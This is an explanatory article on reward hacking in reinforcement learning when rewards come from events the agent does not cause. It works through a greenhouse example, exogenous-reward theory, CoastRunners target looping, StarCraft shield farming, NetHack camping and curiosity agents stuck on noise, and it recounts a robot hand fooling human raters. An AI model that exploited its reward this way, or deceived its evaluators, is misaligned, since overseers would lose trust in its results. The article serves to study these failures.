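# Reward hacking through events outside the agent's control

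## Reward, control and events the agent does not cause

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high score while defeating the score's intended purpose. In some cases, the score comes from events the system did not cause. For example, a game-playing program might wait where a target reappears on a timer, or an advertising system might get credit for a purchase the customer would have made anyway.

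These cases arise mostly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which is one full run of the task. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

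In an invented example, a greenhouse owner wants a robot to keep every tray of seedlings watered, which is the intended goal. No instrument measures whether seedlings are well looked after, so the owner gives the robot one point for each litre of water that a sensor on its arm detects running into the tray beside it. This is the proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the goal. The robot can carry 4 litres a day round the trays, but the roof leaks over one corner, and on rainy days, which are half of all days, 10 litres run into the tray underneath. A robot that does its round earns 4 points a day. A robot that parks under the leak averages 5, earning 10 on rainy days and nothing on dry ones. Training therefore favours parking, and the seedlings in the other trays dry out.

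*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early description of reward hacking that fits this robot: the objective has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Others have since proposed formal definitions. The paper's example was an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so disables its vision. Unlike that robot, which tampers with its sensor, the greenhouse robot tampers with nothing and has only learned where to stand to earn points from real water.

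### Two senses of "outside the agent's control"

The rain is an exogenous event because nothing the robot does affects whether it rains or how much. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) gives two practical cases. A small investor decides how many shares to hold, but that decision does not affect the share price. A dam operator decides how much water to release but does not control the rainfall that fills the reservoir.

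Other events happen only because the agent acts, but the agent cannot control their outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) introduces a minimal environment, SkillLuck, with such an event. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determines the reward, with one choice giving 1 and the other 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin determines the reward and the last action has no effect. While the agent still acts at random, both branches give an average reward of 0.5. It has no reason to avoid the coin toss until it learns which last action on the skill branch gives 1 every time.

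A lottery is an intermediate case between the rain and the coin. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) opens with two people who each buy a ticket, one of whom wins a million dollars. The draw would take place without either of them, so it is exogenous, but nobody wins without a ticket. The coin in SkillLuck can be described in the same way if we suppose that somebody tossed it beforehand and hid the result, so that choosing the luck branch uncovers it. Li and colleagues do this formally with a structural causal model, a set of equations that moves all the randomness into background variables, so that one can ask what a different action would have earned with the same luck. On this description, the agent decides in both cases whether the outcome counts towards its reward.

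An event is exogenous in the strict sense only if no sequence of actions, however long, affects it. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies teams of agents in environments where outside factors set the conditions for an episode. It separates the parts of the state that the team's current action updates directly from the parts that depend mainly on the opponent or the environment. The second group may still respond to the team's earlier actions, so a test that covers only one step could label some things exogenous that the agents can influence over a longer period.

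### Splitting the reward in two

In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) worked out what follows when part of the state is exogenous. Their conference slides start with a car that learns to drive its owner to work. The car chooses the turns, but other drivers determine most of the travel time.

They write the state as a pair (e, x), where x is the exogenous part and e is the endogenous part, the part that actions can influence. The split is valid if the probabilities of the next state factor as follows:

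P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

The action a appears only in the factor for e′. In the greenhouse, tomorrow's weather depends on today's weather and on nothing else, while the robot's next position depends on where it is and what it does. The theory needs one more assumption, that the reward is a sum of two terms, only one of which involves the action:

r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a)

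Under these two assumptions the value function, meaning the expected return from a state under the best policy, splits in the same way:

V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x)

V_exo(x) = r_exo(x) + γ · E[V_exo(x′)]

V_end(e, x) = maxₐ { r_end(e, x, a) + γ · E[V_end(e′, x′)] }

The rewards here are averages, and the values on the right are for one fewer step remaining. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the agent picks the action that maximises r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a). The exogenous term does not depend on the action, so it comes out of the maximum as a constant. With more steps left, x′ does not depend on the action either, so the expected future exogenous value also comes out of the maximum, and V_exo does not depend on the agent's choices.

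Every policy collects the same V_exo, so any policy that is optimal for the endogenous part alone is optimal for the whole problem. Trimponias and Dietterich's later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), defines exogenous variables through causal graphs and keeps the same result.

A practical problem in a mobile-phone network motivated the theory. The agent sets a signal-power threshold that determines when a phone may switch to a frequency band with a stronger signal. The reward for each hour is minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. That percentage depends heavily on how many customers are active and what they are doing, which varies with news, special events and traffic accidents. Atmospheric conditions can also change the capacity of the radio channels. If the agent tries a new threshold just before a football match, the reward may fall for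 reasons unrelated to the threshold.

Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator by joining segments of five days of hourly data from a network with 105 cells. In it they ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the expected return from each action in each state. One learner received the full reward throughout. For the others, the researchers searched early data for combinations of state variables that evolved independently of the action and the rest of the state, and fitted a linear regression to predict the reward from those combinations. These learners then received only the residual, the part of the reward that the regression did not predict. Their policies converged in 165 steps. By then the full-reward learner had achieved 73 per cent of their improvement over the manufacturer's recommended settings, and it needed another 90 steps to achieve the rest. The simulation covers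 only one network, but its result is consistent with the lemma, since the customers' behaviour slowed learning without changing the improvement eventually reached.

Removing exogenous reward does not always speed up learning. It lowers the variance of the return only if the variance of the exogenous return exceeds −2 times its covariance with the endogenous return. When the two returns tend to move in opposite directions, they partly cancel, so removing the exogenous part can increase the variance. Dietterich and colleagues built a small test problem that fails the condition, with an exogenous variance of 0.235 against a threshold of 0.388. As they expected, a learner trained with exactly the right exogenous reward removed learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward.

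### Exposure

Suppose the greenhouse owner takes the sensor off the robot's arm and puts one in every tray. The leak now adds 10 points on every rainy day, wherever the robot is. Since it rains on half of all days, the leak adds an average of 5 points a day to every policy and doesn't change which is best. The robot that does its round averages 4 + 5 = 9 points a day and the robot that parks averages 0 + 5 = 5, so doing the round is still better by 4 points, as it would be without the leak. The bonus is part of r_exo, so by the lemma, training can ignore it.

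With the sensor on the arm, rain still adds 10 points on the same days, but only if the robot is in the corner. The bonus now depends on the robot's position as well as the weather, so it belongs to r_end. The lemma still holds but gives no protection, because r_end is a function of x as well as of e and a. A reward can therefore be "endogenous" even if all of it comes from rain.

An agent therefore needs some control over its exposure to an event in order to exploit one that it does not cause. It may control whether it is present when the event happens, when it acts, or whether the reward system attributes the event to it. The greenhouse robot at first controlled only whether it was present. If it can also look at the sky before it sets out, it can park on rainy days and do its round on dry ones, which earns (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 points a day on average, compared with 5 for parking every day.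 The exploit earns more because the robot has better information about the rain, even though it cannot influence the rain. If all the trays had sensors, looking at the sky would not increase its reward, since doing the round would be the better choice in any weather.

Exposure by itself is not a sign of reward hacking. In one experiment by Maran and colleagues, a simulated taxi delivered passengers on a grid where random congestion blocked certain points, and the taxi observed at each step which points were blocked. A taxi that steers around a jam is adapting to an event it did not cause, as its passengers want it to. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about stock control, where a shop cannot influence demand but must consider it when ordering. The paper counts the 2018 decomposition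 among methods that filter out the exogenous process and so risk discarding information that a good policy needs. This warning is right for a learner that can no longer see x, but it applies less well to the 2018 experiments, in which every learner still observed the whole state and only the reward changed.

### How training assigns credit

A learning algorithm receives the total reward and has no label on it for what came from where. The effect is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return G. The basic formula, as Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is

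∇E[G] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ∇log π(Aₜ | Xₜ) · (Gₜ − V(Xₜ)) ]

Here Xₜ and Aₜ are the state and the action at step t, and π(Aₜ | Xₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The term ∇log π is the change in the parameters that would make the action more probable. Gₜ is the return, the sum of the discounted rewards from step t onwards, and V(Xₜ) is the average return that this policy gets from that state. The update makes an action more probable if the return that followed it was above this average, and less probable if it was below. The formula leaves out rewards that arrived before the action, since the action cannot have caused them, but it does not test whether the action caused the rewards that arrived afterwards. Mesnard and colleagues describe this as reasoning *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after it, therefore because of it". In their example, a girl plays a poor game of football,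 her side wins because of a strong teammate she has never met before, and the update makes all her mistakes more likely next time.

The greenhouse example shows how this affects training. Suppose the robot currently does its round on half the days and parks in the corner on the other half, without seeing the weather beforehand. The table gives the points for each combination of action and weather, then those points minus the overall average (the factor Gₜ − V in the formula), and finally the original points minus the average for days with that weather.

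| Sensor position | Action | Weather | Points | Minus overall average | Minus average for that weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every tray | Round | Rain | 14 | +7 | +2 |
| In every tray | Round | Dry | 4 | −3 | +2 |
| In every tray | Park | Rain | 10 | +3 | −2 |
| In every tray | Park | Dry | 0 | −7 | −2 |
| On the arm | Round | Rain | 4 | −0.5 | −3 |
| On the arm | Round | Dry | 4 | −0.5 | +2 |
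| On the arm | Park | Rain | 10 | +5.5 | +3 |
| On the arm | Park | Dry | 0 | −4.5 | −2 |

With sensors in every tray, half of the updates go in the wrong direction. Parking on a rainy day scores +3 and so becomes more likely, while doing the round on a dry day scores −3 and becomes less likely. Averaged over the weather, the round scores +2 and parking −2, so the updates are correct on average. Mesnard and colleagues describe the formula as unbiased but high in variance, and here the rain accounts for 25 of the 29 units of variance in the daily points. If the reward were unrelated to the actions, the average update would be zero, leaving only noise.

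Noise of this kind increases the amount of data needed to estimate a policy's value. Dietterich and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the variance of the return divided by δε² is enough trials to estimate that value to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ. The variance for doing the round is 25, so estimating its value to within 1 point with 95 per cent confidence takes 25 / 0.05 = 500 days under this bound. In a greenhouse with a sound roof, the round would earn 4 points every day, so one day would be enough. The bound is loose, but the number of trials grows in proportion to the variance, which is why the talk slides warn of tiny step sizes for policy gradients.

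*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proposes the remedy shown in the last column of the table, which is to compare each return with the average for the exogenous inputs that occurred instead of the average over all of them. With sensors in every tray, all four updates then point the right way and the variance falls from 29 to 4. Mao and colleagues found that such baselines consistently made training more stable and led to better policies in queuing systems, computer networks and simulated walking robots. Mesnard and colleagues extended the idea to information that the agent learns only in hindsight, such as how good the teammate turned out to be. The correction introduces no bias as long as that information is independent of the agent's action.

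The robot with the sensor on its arm gets no such help. Subtracting the average for the day's weather makes its updates less noisy, but parking still comes out at +0.5 on average and the round at −0.5. The correction preserves the expected gradient, which points to the corner because parking really does earn more of the proxy reward. Li and colleagues prove that their method, which divides the reward among actions according to what each of them caused, also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They present this as a merit, which it is when the reward is right. A learner with too little data may drift towards the corner or away from it by chance, but a learner with plenty of data will settle there. Better credit assignment removes errors that come from chance but does not affect an exploit that the reward function itself rewards.

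The agent's contribution can be measured against a no-action baseline, which is the reward it would have earned had it done nothing. Subtracting this baseline from the actual reward gives the difference the agent's actions made. Amodei and colleagues proposed a similar comparison for limiting side effects, between the future under the agent's policy and the future under a passive policy π_null. They noted that passivity can be hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not really doing nothing.

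For exogenous events the calculation can be simple. The robot does not affect the rain, so the owner can use the recorded weather to work out what an idle robot would have earned. Liang and colleagues use the same fact to evaluate any number of policies from one record of exogenous events, provided that the reward function and the effects of actions on the controllable state are known. With sensors in every tray, an idle robot earns 5 points a day, and subtracting these from the 9 points for the round leaves the 4 that the robot carried. With the sensor on the arm, the result depends on where the idle robot stands. If it stands at its charging point, it earns nothing, so parking in the corner appears to contribute 5 points a day. If it is already in the corner, it earns those 5 points by doing nothing, so the contribution is zero.

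## Agents that wait for targets and shields to come back

In the greenhouse, rain fell whether or not the robot was there to collect it. Some games instead give points for things that the agent uses up and the game then restores, such as targets that reappear or shields that recharge. These events are not strictly exogenous, because a target can only reappear after something has knocked it over. But the agent cannot influence the rule that restores the target or how long that takes. It controls its position and timing, which it can use to collect the same reward many times.

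### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that the company trained on the game. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

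The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. While doing this it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it never finished the race. It still scored, on average, 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

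The agent controlled where the boat went and when it arrived, but it could not make the targets come back sooner. If the boat arrived too early, it would find nothing to hit, and arriving late would delay the next set of targets. The game's timer therefore limited how many points the boat could score in the lagoon, and training produced a circular route timed to the targets' return.

Comparing this boat with a no-action baseline, like the passive policy that Amodei and colleagues discussed, would not expose the problem. A boat that never moves hits no targets, so the comparison would credit the agent with every point. The agent did cause those points, but hitting the same three targets repeatedly brings the boat no closer to the finish.

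### Why circling pays more than finishing

An invented boat game with simpler numbers shows how large the advantage can be. The boat starts beside a lagoon, 150 steps from the finish line. Finishing pays 200 points and ends the episode. A loop around the lagoon takes 20 steps and pays 30 points at the end, by which time the targets are ready again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans are worth

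finish: 200 · 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 200 · 0.221 ≈ 44.3

loop forever: 30 · (0.99²⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰ + 0.99⁶⁰ + …) = 30 · 0.99²⁰ / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 134.8

so looping is worth about three times as much. The boat could also loop for a while and then race, but it would never have a reason to stop looping. One more loop adds 24.5 points and delays the finish by 20 steps, which takes 18 per cent, or 8.1 points, off the value of finishing. The same comparison holds after every loop, so the best policy postpones the finish for ever.

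Varying the game's numbers one at a time shows how much each would have to change before racing straight to the finish became better than looping forever.

| What changes | Original value | Finishing is better from |
|---|---|---|
| Points for finishing | 200 | 609 or more |
| Steps to the finish | 150 | 39 or fewer |
| Points per loop | 30 | 9 or fewer |
| Steps before the targets are ready again | 20 | 52 or more |
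| Penalty for each step before the finish | 0 | about 4.1 or more |

No choice of discount factor reverses the result. A lower factor reduces the value of the distant finish more than that of the nearby loops, while a higher one gives more weight to the endless later loops. The finish compares best at a factor of about 0.993, where it is still worth only 35 per cent as much as looping. A time limit does not help by itself either. In the 150 steps it takes to finish the race, the boat can complete seven loops and earn 210 points, which is more than the 200 for finishing even without discounting. Limiting how often the targets come back does work, because the finish is the only reward left once the last set is gone, so the boat still finishes, though it may be late.

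The exploit thus depends on distances and timers as much as on the points. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about CoastRunners in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon or the targets were in slightly different places. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path may be a sensible way to encourage it to follow the path, as long as the items don't reappear.

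### Shields that recharge

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit, and all the agents share one reward. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy. A battle ends when one side has lost all its units or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents. The stated goal is to maximize the share of battles won.

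The default reward also gives points for progress towards a win. According to *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the team earns points for the damage it deals, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. Damage to shields counts too. All units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have a shield that attackers must remove before they can reduce the unit's health. If nobody damages the unit for a while, its shield regenerates, but its health does not. The reward function rewards all shield damage and deducts nothing when the shield regenerates.

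Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the trained policies repeatedly let Protoss units recover their shields and then damaged them again, instead of killing the units when they had the chance. The agents decided when to fire and allowed the recharge to begin by holding back, but the game's rules fixed how long the recharge took and how much shield returned.

In one of the battles, three Stalkers face five Zealots. A Zealot has 100 health points and 50 shield points, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), so the five have 750 between them. A team that wins without letting any shield recharge earns 750 points for damage, 50 for the kills and 200 for victory, or 1,000 in total. If all five shields recharge once from empty, the team can earn another 250 points, which is more than the bonus for winning.

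The environment then rescales these rewards so that the highest intended return is 20. *SMAClite* (2023), a lighter version of the benchmark, warns that returns can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. A return above 20 therefore shows that a team has collected some of the same points more than once.

Stalkers shoot from a distance but lose to Zealots at close quarters. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that the only way to win is to "kite" the Zealots for at least 100 steps, which means repeatedly shooting and then retreating before the Zealots catch up. A team that has learned to do this can also stay out of reach while the shields recharge, as the exploit requires.

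*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same behaviour with a different training algorithm, MA-Trace. MA-Trace mastered every battle in the benchmark except the one with the three Stalkers. After brief training, its team won that battle almost every time, but later the win rate fell and became unstable while the average return rose quickly. The paper gives shield farming as the apparent explanation, and Samvelyan's first-hand account makes this likely.

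The team was already winning when further training on the same reward led it away from winning, so it had not simply failed to discover how to win. A researcher who watched only the return would have seen an improvement. The exploit was visible because the benchmark reports the win rate separately from the training reward. CoastRunners had no such second measure, so the researchers had to look at what the boat was doing.

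### Camping in NetHack

The same incentive had a less clear-cut effect in NetHack, a dungeon game. To win, a player must descend through around 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Hardly any training run would reach a reward given only for winning, so *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which made the game available for reinforcement learning, includes a task that rewards each increase in the game's score. Early in the game, the score comes mainly from killing monsters and descending levels.

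The NetHack competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference ranked entries by the number of ascensions, or wins, and then by median score. No entry came close to ascending, so median score decided the ranking. Dharna and colleagues say that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters repeatedly instead of going deeper. The player doesn't control when new monsters arrive, but can choose to stay where the weaker ones do.

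The NetHack agents' behaviour was only partly learned. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the restriction to the top levels as intentional, and hand-written programs took the first three places. The best entry in the neural network category used a trained network for fighting, but hand-written rules decided when it should fight, eat or explore. AutoAscend, the overall winner, followed a fixed plan. It stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended quickly, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). NetHack is therefore weaker evidence than CoastRunners about what training does, but it shows that the incentive lies in the score, since people who tuned their programs by hand responded to it too.

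Staying near the surface sometimes makes sense. It protects weak characters from dangerous monsters, and AutoAscend used the time to prepare for going deeper. But a character that does not explore can run out of food, and Hambro and colleagues think this probably contributed to the very large number of deaths among characters that had fainted from hunger.

NetHack also differs from the boat race in that camping is far from the highest-scoring strategy. The winning program's median score was 5,300, whereas human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million, so camping is attractive only to a player that cannot survive further down. A more capable agent trained on the same score would have a reason to leave the early levels. In CoastRunners, circling scored more than any normal race could, so a more capable agent would only circle more efficiently.

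### Shaping rewards that cancel

The damage reward in StarCraft is an example of reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal that it would rarely reach by chance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward

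F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary task reward. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back.

Suppose the boat passes three points on the course, A, B and C, and the designer wants to reward progress. If the boat gets 10 points each time it moves forward to B or C, it can earn 20 points per circuit by going from A to B to C and back to A. With potentials of 0, 10 and 20 at A, B and C, and γ = 0.99, the three moves instead earn 9.9, 9.8 and −20. Discounted to the start of the circuit, these rewards add up to 9.9 + 0.99 · 9.8 − 0.99² · 20 = 0, because the penalty for returning to A cancels the earlier gains.

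The same cancellation happens on any route. Written out in full, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

When the shaping rewards are summed, each potential after the first cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, if the potential is bounded and is zero once an episode has ended. A loop of n steps that returns to s₀ adds (γⁿ − 1) · Φ(s₀), which is exactly zero without discounting. With discounting it may not be zero, but circling still has no advantage, because every policy receives the same total of −Φ(s₀) over the whole run. Shaping therefore shifts the value of all plans from a given state by the same amount and does not change their order.

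Ng and colleagues also proved that if the extra reward depends on the agent's moves in a way that does not fit this formula, it changes the best policy for some environment and task reward. The formula is therefore the only form of shaping that is sure to be safe when the designer does not know in advance how the environment behaves.

The default StarCraft reward does not fit the potential-based formula. If the potential is minus the enemy's total health and shields, removing 50 shield points raises it by 50 and letting them regenerate lowers it by 50. The benchmark adds reward for the first change but subtracts nothing for the second. A potential-based version would subtract reward for every shield point that regenerated, so the team would gain nothing from a cycle of damage and recovery.

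CoastRunners is harder to repair in this way, because the theorem preserves the best policy under whatever task reward the designer starts with. In the invented race, that reward includes the 30 points per loop, so the best policy is to circle. Adding any potential changes the value of looping to 134.8 − Φ(s₀) and the value of finishing to 44.3 − Φ(s₀), which leaves looping ahead by 90.5 points. For the theorem to help, the designer would first have to decide that finishing is the task and the targets are only guidance, and then replace the target points with a potential.

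### Repairs and later work

OpenAI suggested several remedies for CoastRunners but did not report testing them on the game. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to complete the course. People could rate its episodes, and a few ratings might have stopped the circling. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer from them that finishing usually matters. But OpenAI warned that many racing games give only a small penalty for leaving the road, and an agent trained on them could wrongly treat it as minor in a setting where it is dangerous.

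Human raters can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people judged from video whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual depth cues. Raters would probably notice that a boat circling in a lagoon is not racing, but ratings work less well when the failure is hard to see.

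Hambro and colleagues proposed ranking future NetHack entries by a measure that better reflects progress, perhaps by recording achievements along the way. An agent cannot raise its score by repeating an achievement that counts only once, although the NetHack Learning Environment's task of reaching a landmark called the Oracle also had an exploit.

The StarCraft benchmark has offered an alternative reward from the start, +1 for winning a battle and −1 for losing it, under which recharging shields earns nothing. But *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard in most of the battles, and in early experiments without the shaped reward, agents learned to leave the fighting to the game's built-in AI. Samvelyan and colleagues also encouraged everyone to use the default reward so that results would be comparable, which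 gave researchers a reason to keep it even though agents could exploit it. Dharna and colleagues mention a patch for the shield exploit, yet agents trained with MA-Trace showed the same behaviour two years after the benchmark appeared.

*JaxMARL* (2023) removed the opportunity by leaving shields out of its StarCraft-like environment and giving Protoss units extra health instead. The paper's reason is that shields recharge only after 10 seconds out of combat, which is unlikely to happen within a single battle. That may be true of ordinary play, but a team that is rewarded for damage and has learned to retreat can stay out of combat long enough for the shields to recharge. The change is a good fix, even though the stated reason underestimates what trained agents do.

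*SMACv2* (2022) reports that algorithms had reached near-perfect performance on the original benchmark after years of improvement, so shield farming had not been a lasting obstacle to learning to win. The paper also found that the battles contained too little randomness. In many of them, a policy that saw only the number of steps elapsed could still win a fair share of the time. The replacement benchmark generates new battles procedurally, so a policy has to respond to what it observes instead of repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

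## Curious agents drawn to random noise

The boat and the StarCraft team earned their points from events in their games. Designers sometimes add an intrinsic reward, which the learning system generates itself, to make an agent explore. This reward usually rises when the agent sees something new or hard to predict. It works well where the agent can learn to predict its surroundings. But random events stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them, so it can keep collecting the reward by watching noise.

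### Paying for surprise

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of why a bonus for surprise is useful. In a 3D maze of nine rooms, the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 point only for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that point alone never found the goal, so they had no success to learn from. Agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time.

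The bonus comes from a second neural network, the forward model, which learns to predict what the agent will see next. The reward at step t is

rₜ = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation, aₜ is the action, and φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. The model gave probability p to the features that then appeared, so an outcome with a low probability earns a high reward. In their experiments, Burda and colleagues used the squared error of the model's prediction f:

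rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Training changes the policy to raise this number and the model to lower it. As the model improves, familiar places stop giving reward, so the agent has to go elsewhere to get more.

Burda and colleagues tested the bonus in 54 environments without giving the agents any game points or telling them when an episode had ended. With one type of features, the agents still scored more than randomly acting agents in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life restores the full wall of bricks that the player knocks out with a ball. The model can already predict the full wall, so the agent gets a larger bonus by staying alive.

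This arrangement depends on the model's error falling with practice. For a random outcome, the average squared error has two parts:

E‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖² = E‖φ(x′) − m‖² + ‖f(x, a) − m‖²

where x′ is the next observation and m is the average of φ(x′) after observation x and action a. Practice brings f closer to m and so shrinks the second part towards zero. The first part is the variance of the outcome itself, which practice does not change. With the logarithmic formula, the reward falls only as far as the outcome's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability.

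In a hypothetical example, an agent sees a single pixel at each step. The pixel's brightness is always 10 in a corridor, and 0 or 10 with equal probability on a faulty screen. The agent's model first predicts 0 for each place, then predicts the average of that 0 and every brightness observed there so far.

| Visit | Average reward in the corridor | Average reward at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 50 |
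| 2nd | 25 | 37.5 |
| 10th | 1 | 27.5 |
| 100th | 0.01 | 25.25 |
| Total for 100 visits | 163 | 2,630 |

The corridor gives a larger reward on the first visit, but the screen gives more from the second visit on, and the screen's reward never falls below 25. A new corridor would give 100, as much as four looks at the screen. If the nearest new corridor is more than four steps away, the agent gets more reward by staying at the screen.

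Burda and colleagues point out that even when the outcome is not truly random, the error stays high if the model is too simple, learns badly or lacks information about something that determines the outcome.

### Flowers and waves in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game, the player explores a large map, trains a team of creatures and earns badges by defeating "gym leaders". An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge, so Peter Whidden first rewarded his agent for seeing unfamiliar screens. Dharna and colleagues published his account of what happened.

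Whidden's system compared each new screen with shrunken copies of the screens the agent had already seen, and used no forward model. If no copy was close enough, the agent received a reward and the system stored the new screen. The agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors, but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. Whidden concluded that the agent could earn more reward by looking at flowers and waves than by "embarking on a journey".

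A memory of past screens would eventually contain every frame of a single short animation, but several independent movements on one screen produce many more combinations. As a made-up example, 8 phases of the water, 4 of the flowers and 20 possible positions for each of three characters give 8 · 4 · 20³ = 256,000 different screens. The game produced these movements on its own, and the agent controlled only whether it was there to see them.

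Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The agent stopped earning repeated rewards from the animations and began to explore the rest of the map. This worked because moving to a new area changes much more of the screen than a few waves do. No single threshold would work in a game where important changes were small and irrelevant ones were large.

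Dharna and colleagues attribute the trap to the combination of a novelty reward, random animations and an agent that observes raw pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present would have earned nothing from their movement. They warn, though, that such an agent might find new ways to trigger novelty in this more abstract description. The cause was easy to see in this case because Whidden could look at the place where the agent had stopped.

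The bonus still broadly served to get the agent moving out of the first town, according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, although the agent had not found the second gym after 50,000 hours of play. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, describes an agent that gets as far as completing Cerulean City, where the second gym is. When the researchers varied parts of the training, they again found agents exploiting particular reward signals.

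### The television in the maze

Researchers knew of this weakness, usually called the noisy-TV problem, long before the Pokémon agent. In the thought experiment, a curious agent comes across a television showing random pictures and never leaves. Burda and colleagues had not seen this happen in their game experiments, so they put a television in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

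They compared random features with inverse-dynamics features. Random features come from a network whose weights are set at random and never trained. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations, so they tend to describe whatever the agent can affect immediately.

The television slowed learning drastically with both types, but when Burda and colleagues ran the experiment for long enough, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. The effect was weaker than in the thought experiment, where the agent never gets away, probably because these agents also earned a point for reaching the goal. An agent that still acts partly at random may reach the goal by chance, and the point then gives it a reason to leave the television. An agent trained only on the bonus would not have that reason.

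### Noise that the agent switches on

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes state noise from action-triggered noise. With state noise, the television is already on when the agent enters the room, which resembles the rain in the greenhouse. With action-triggered noise, the agent holds the remote control. This is closer to the coin in SkillLuck, which the agent chooses to toss.

Inverse-dynamics features can filter out static from a television the agent does not control. The static does not help the network infer whether the agent turned left or moved forward, so the network does not need to represent it. If the features φ leave out the static, the forward model does not have to predict it, and the static adds no prediction error.

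This filter fails when the agent has a remote control. A new picture on the screen is then the best evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the network learns to represent the picture well enough to detect the change. As a result, the forward model has to predict features that depend on a randomly chosen channel. It can learn that pressing the button changes the picture, but not what the next picture will be.

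Even when the filter works, its features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, as Burda and colleagues note. For example, a gate that opens on a timer could be the only way forward, but like the static, it would not help guess the agent's last action.

### Rewarding unfamiliar observations

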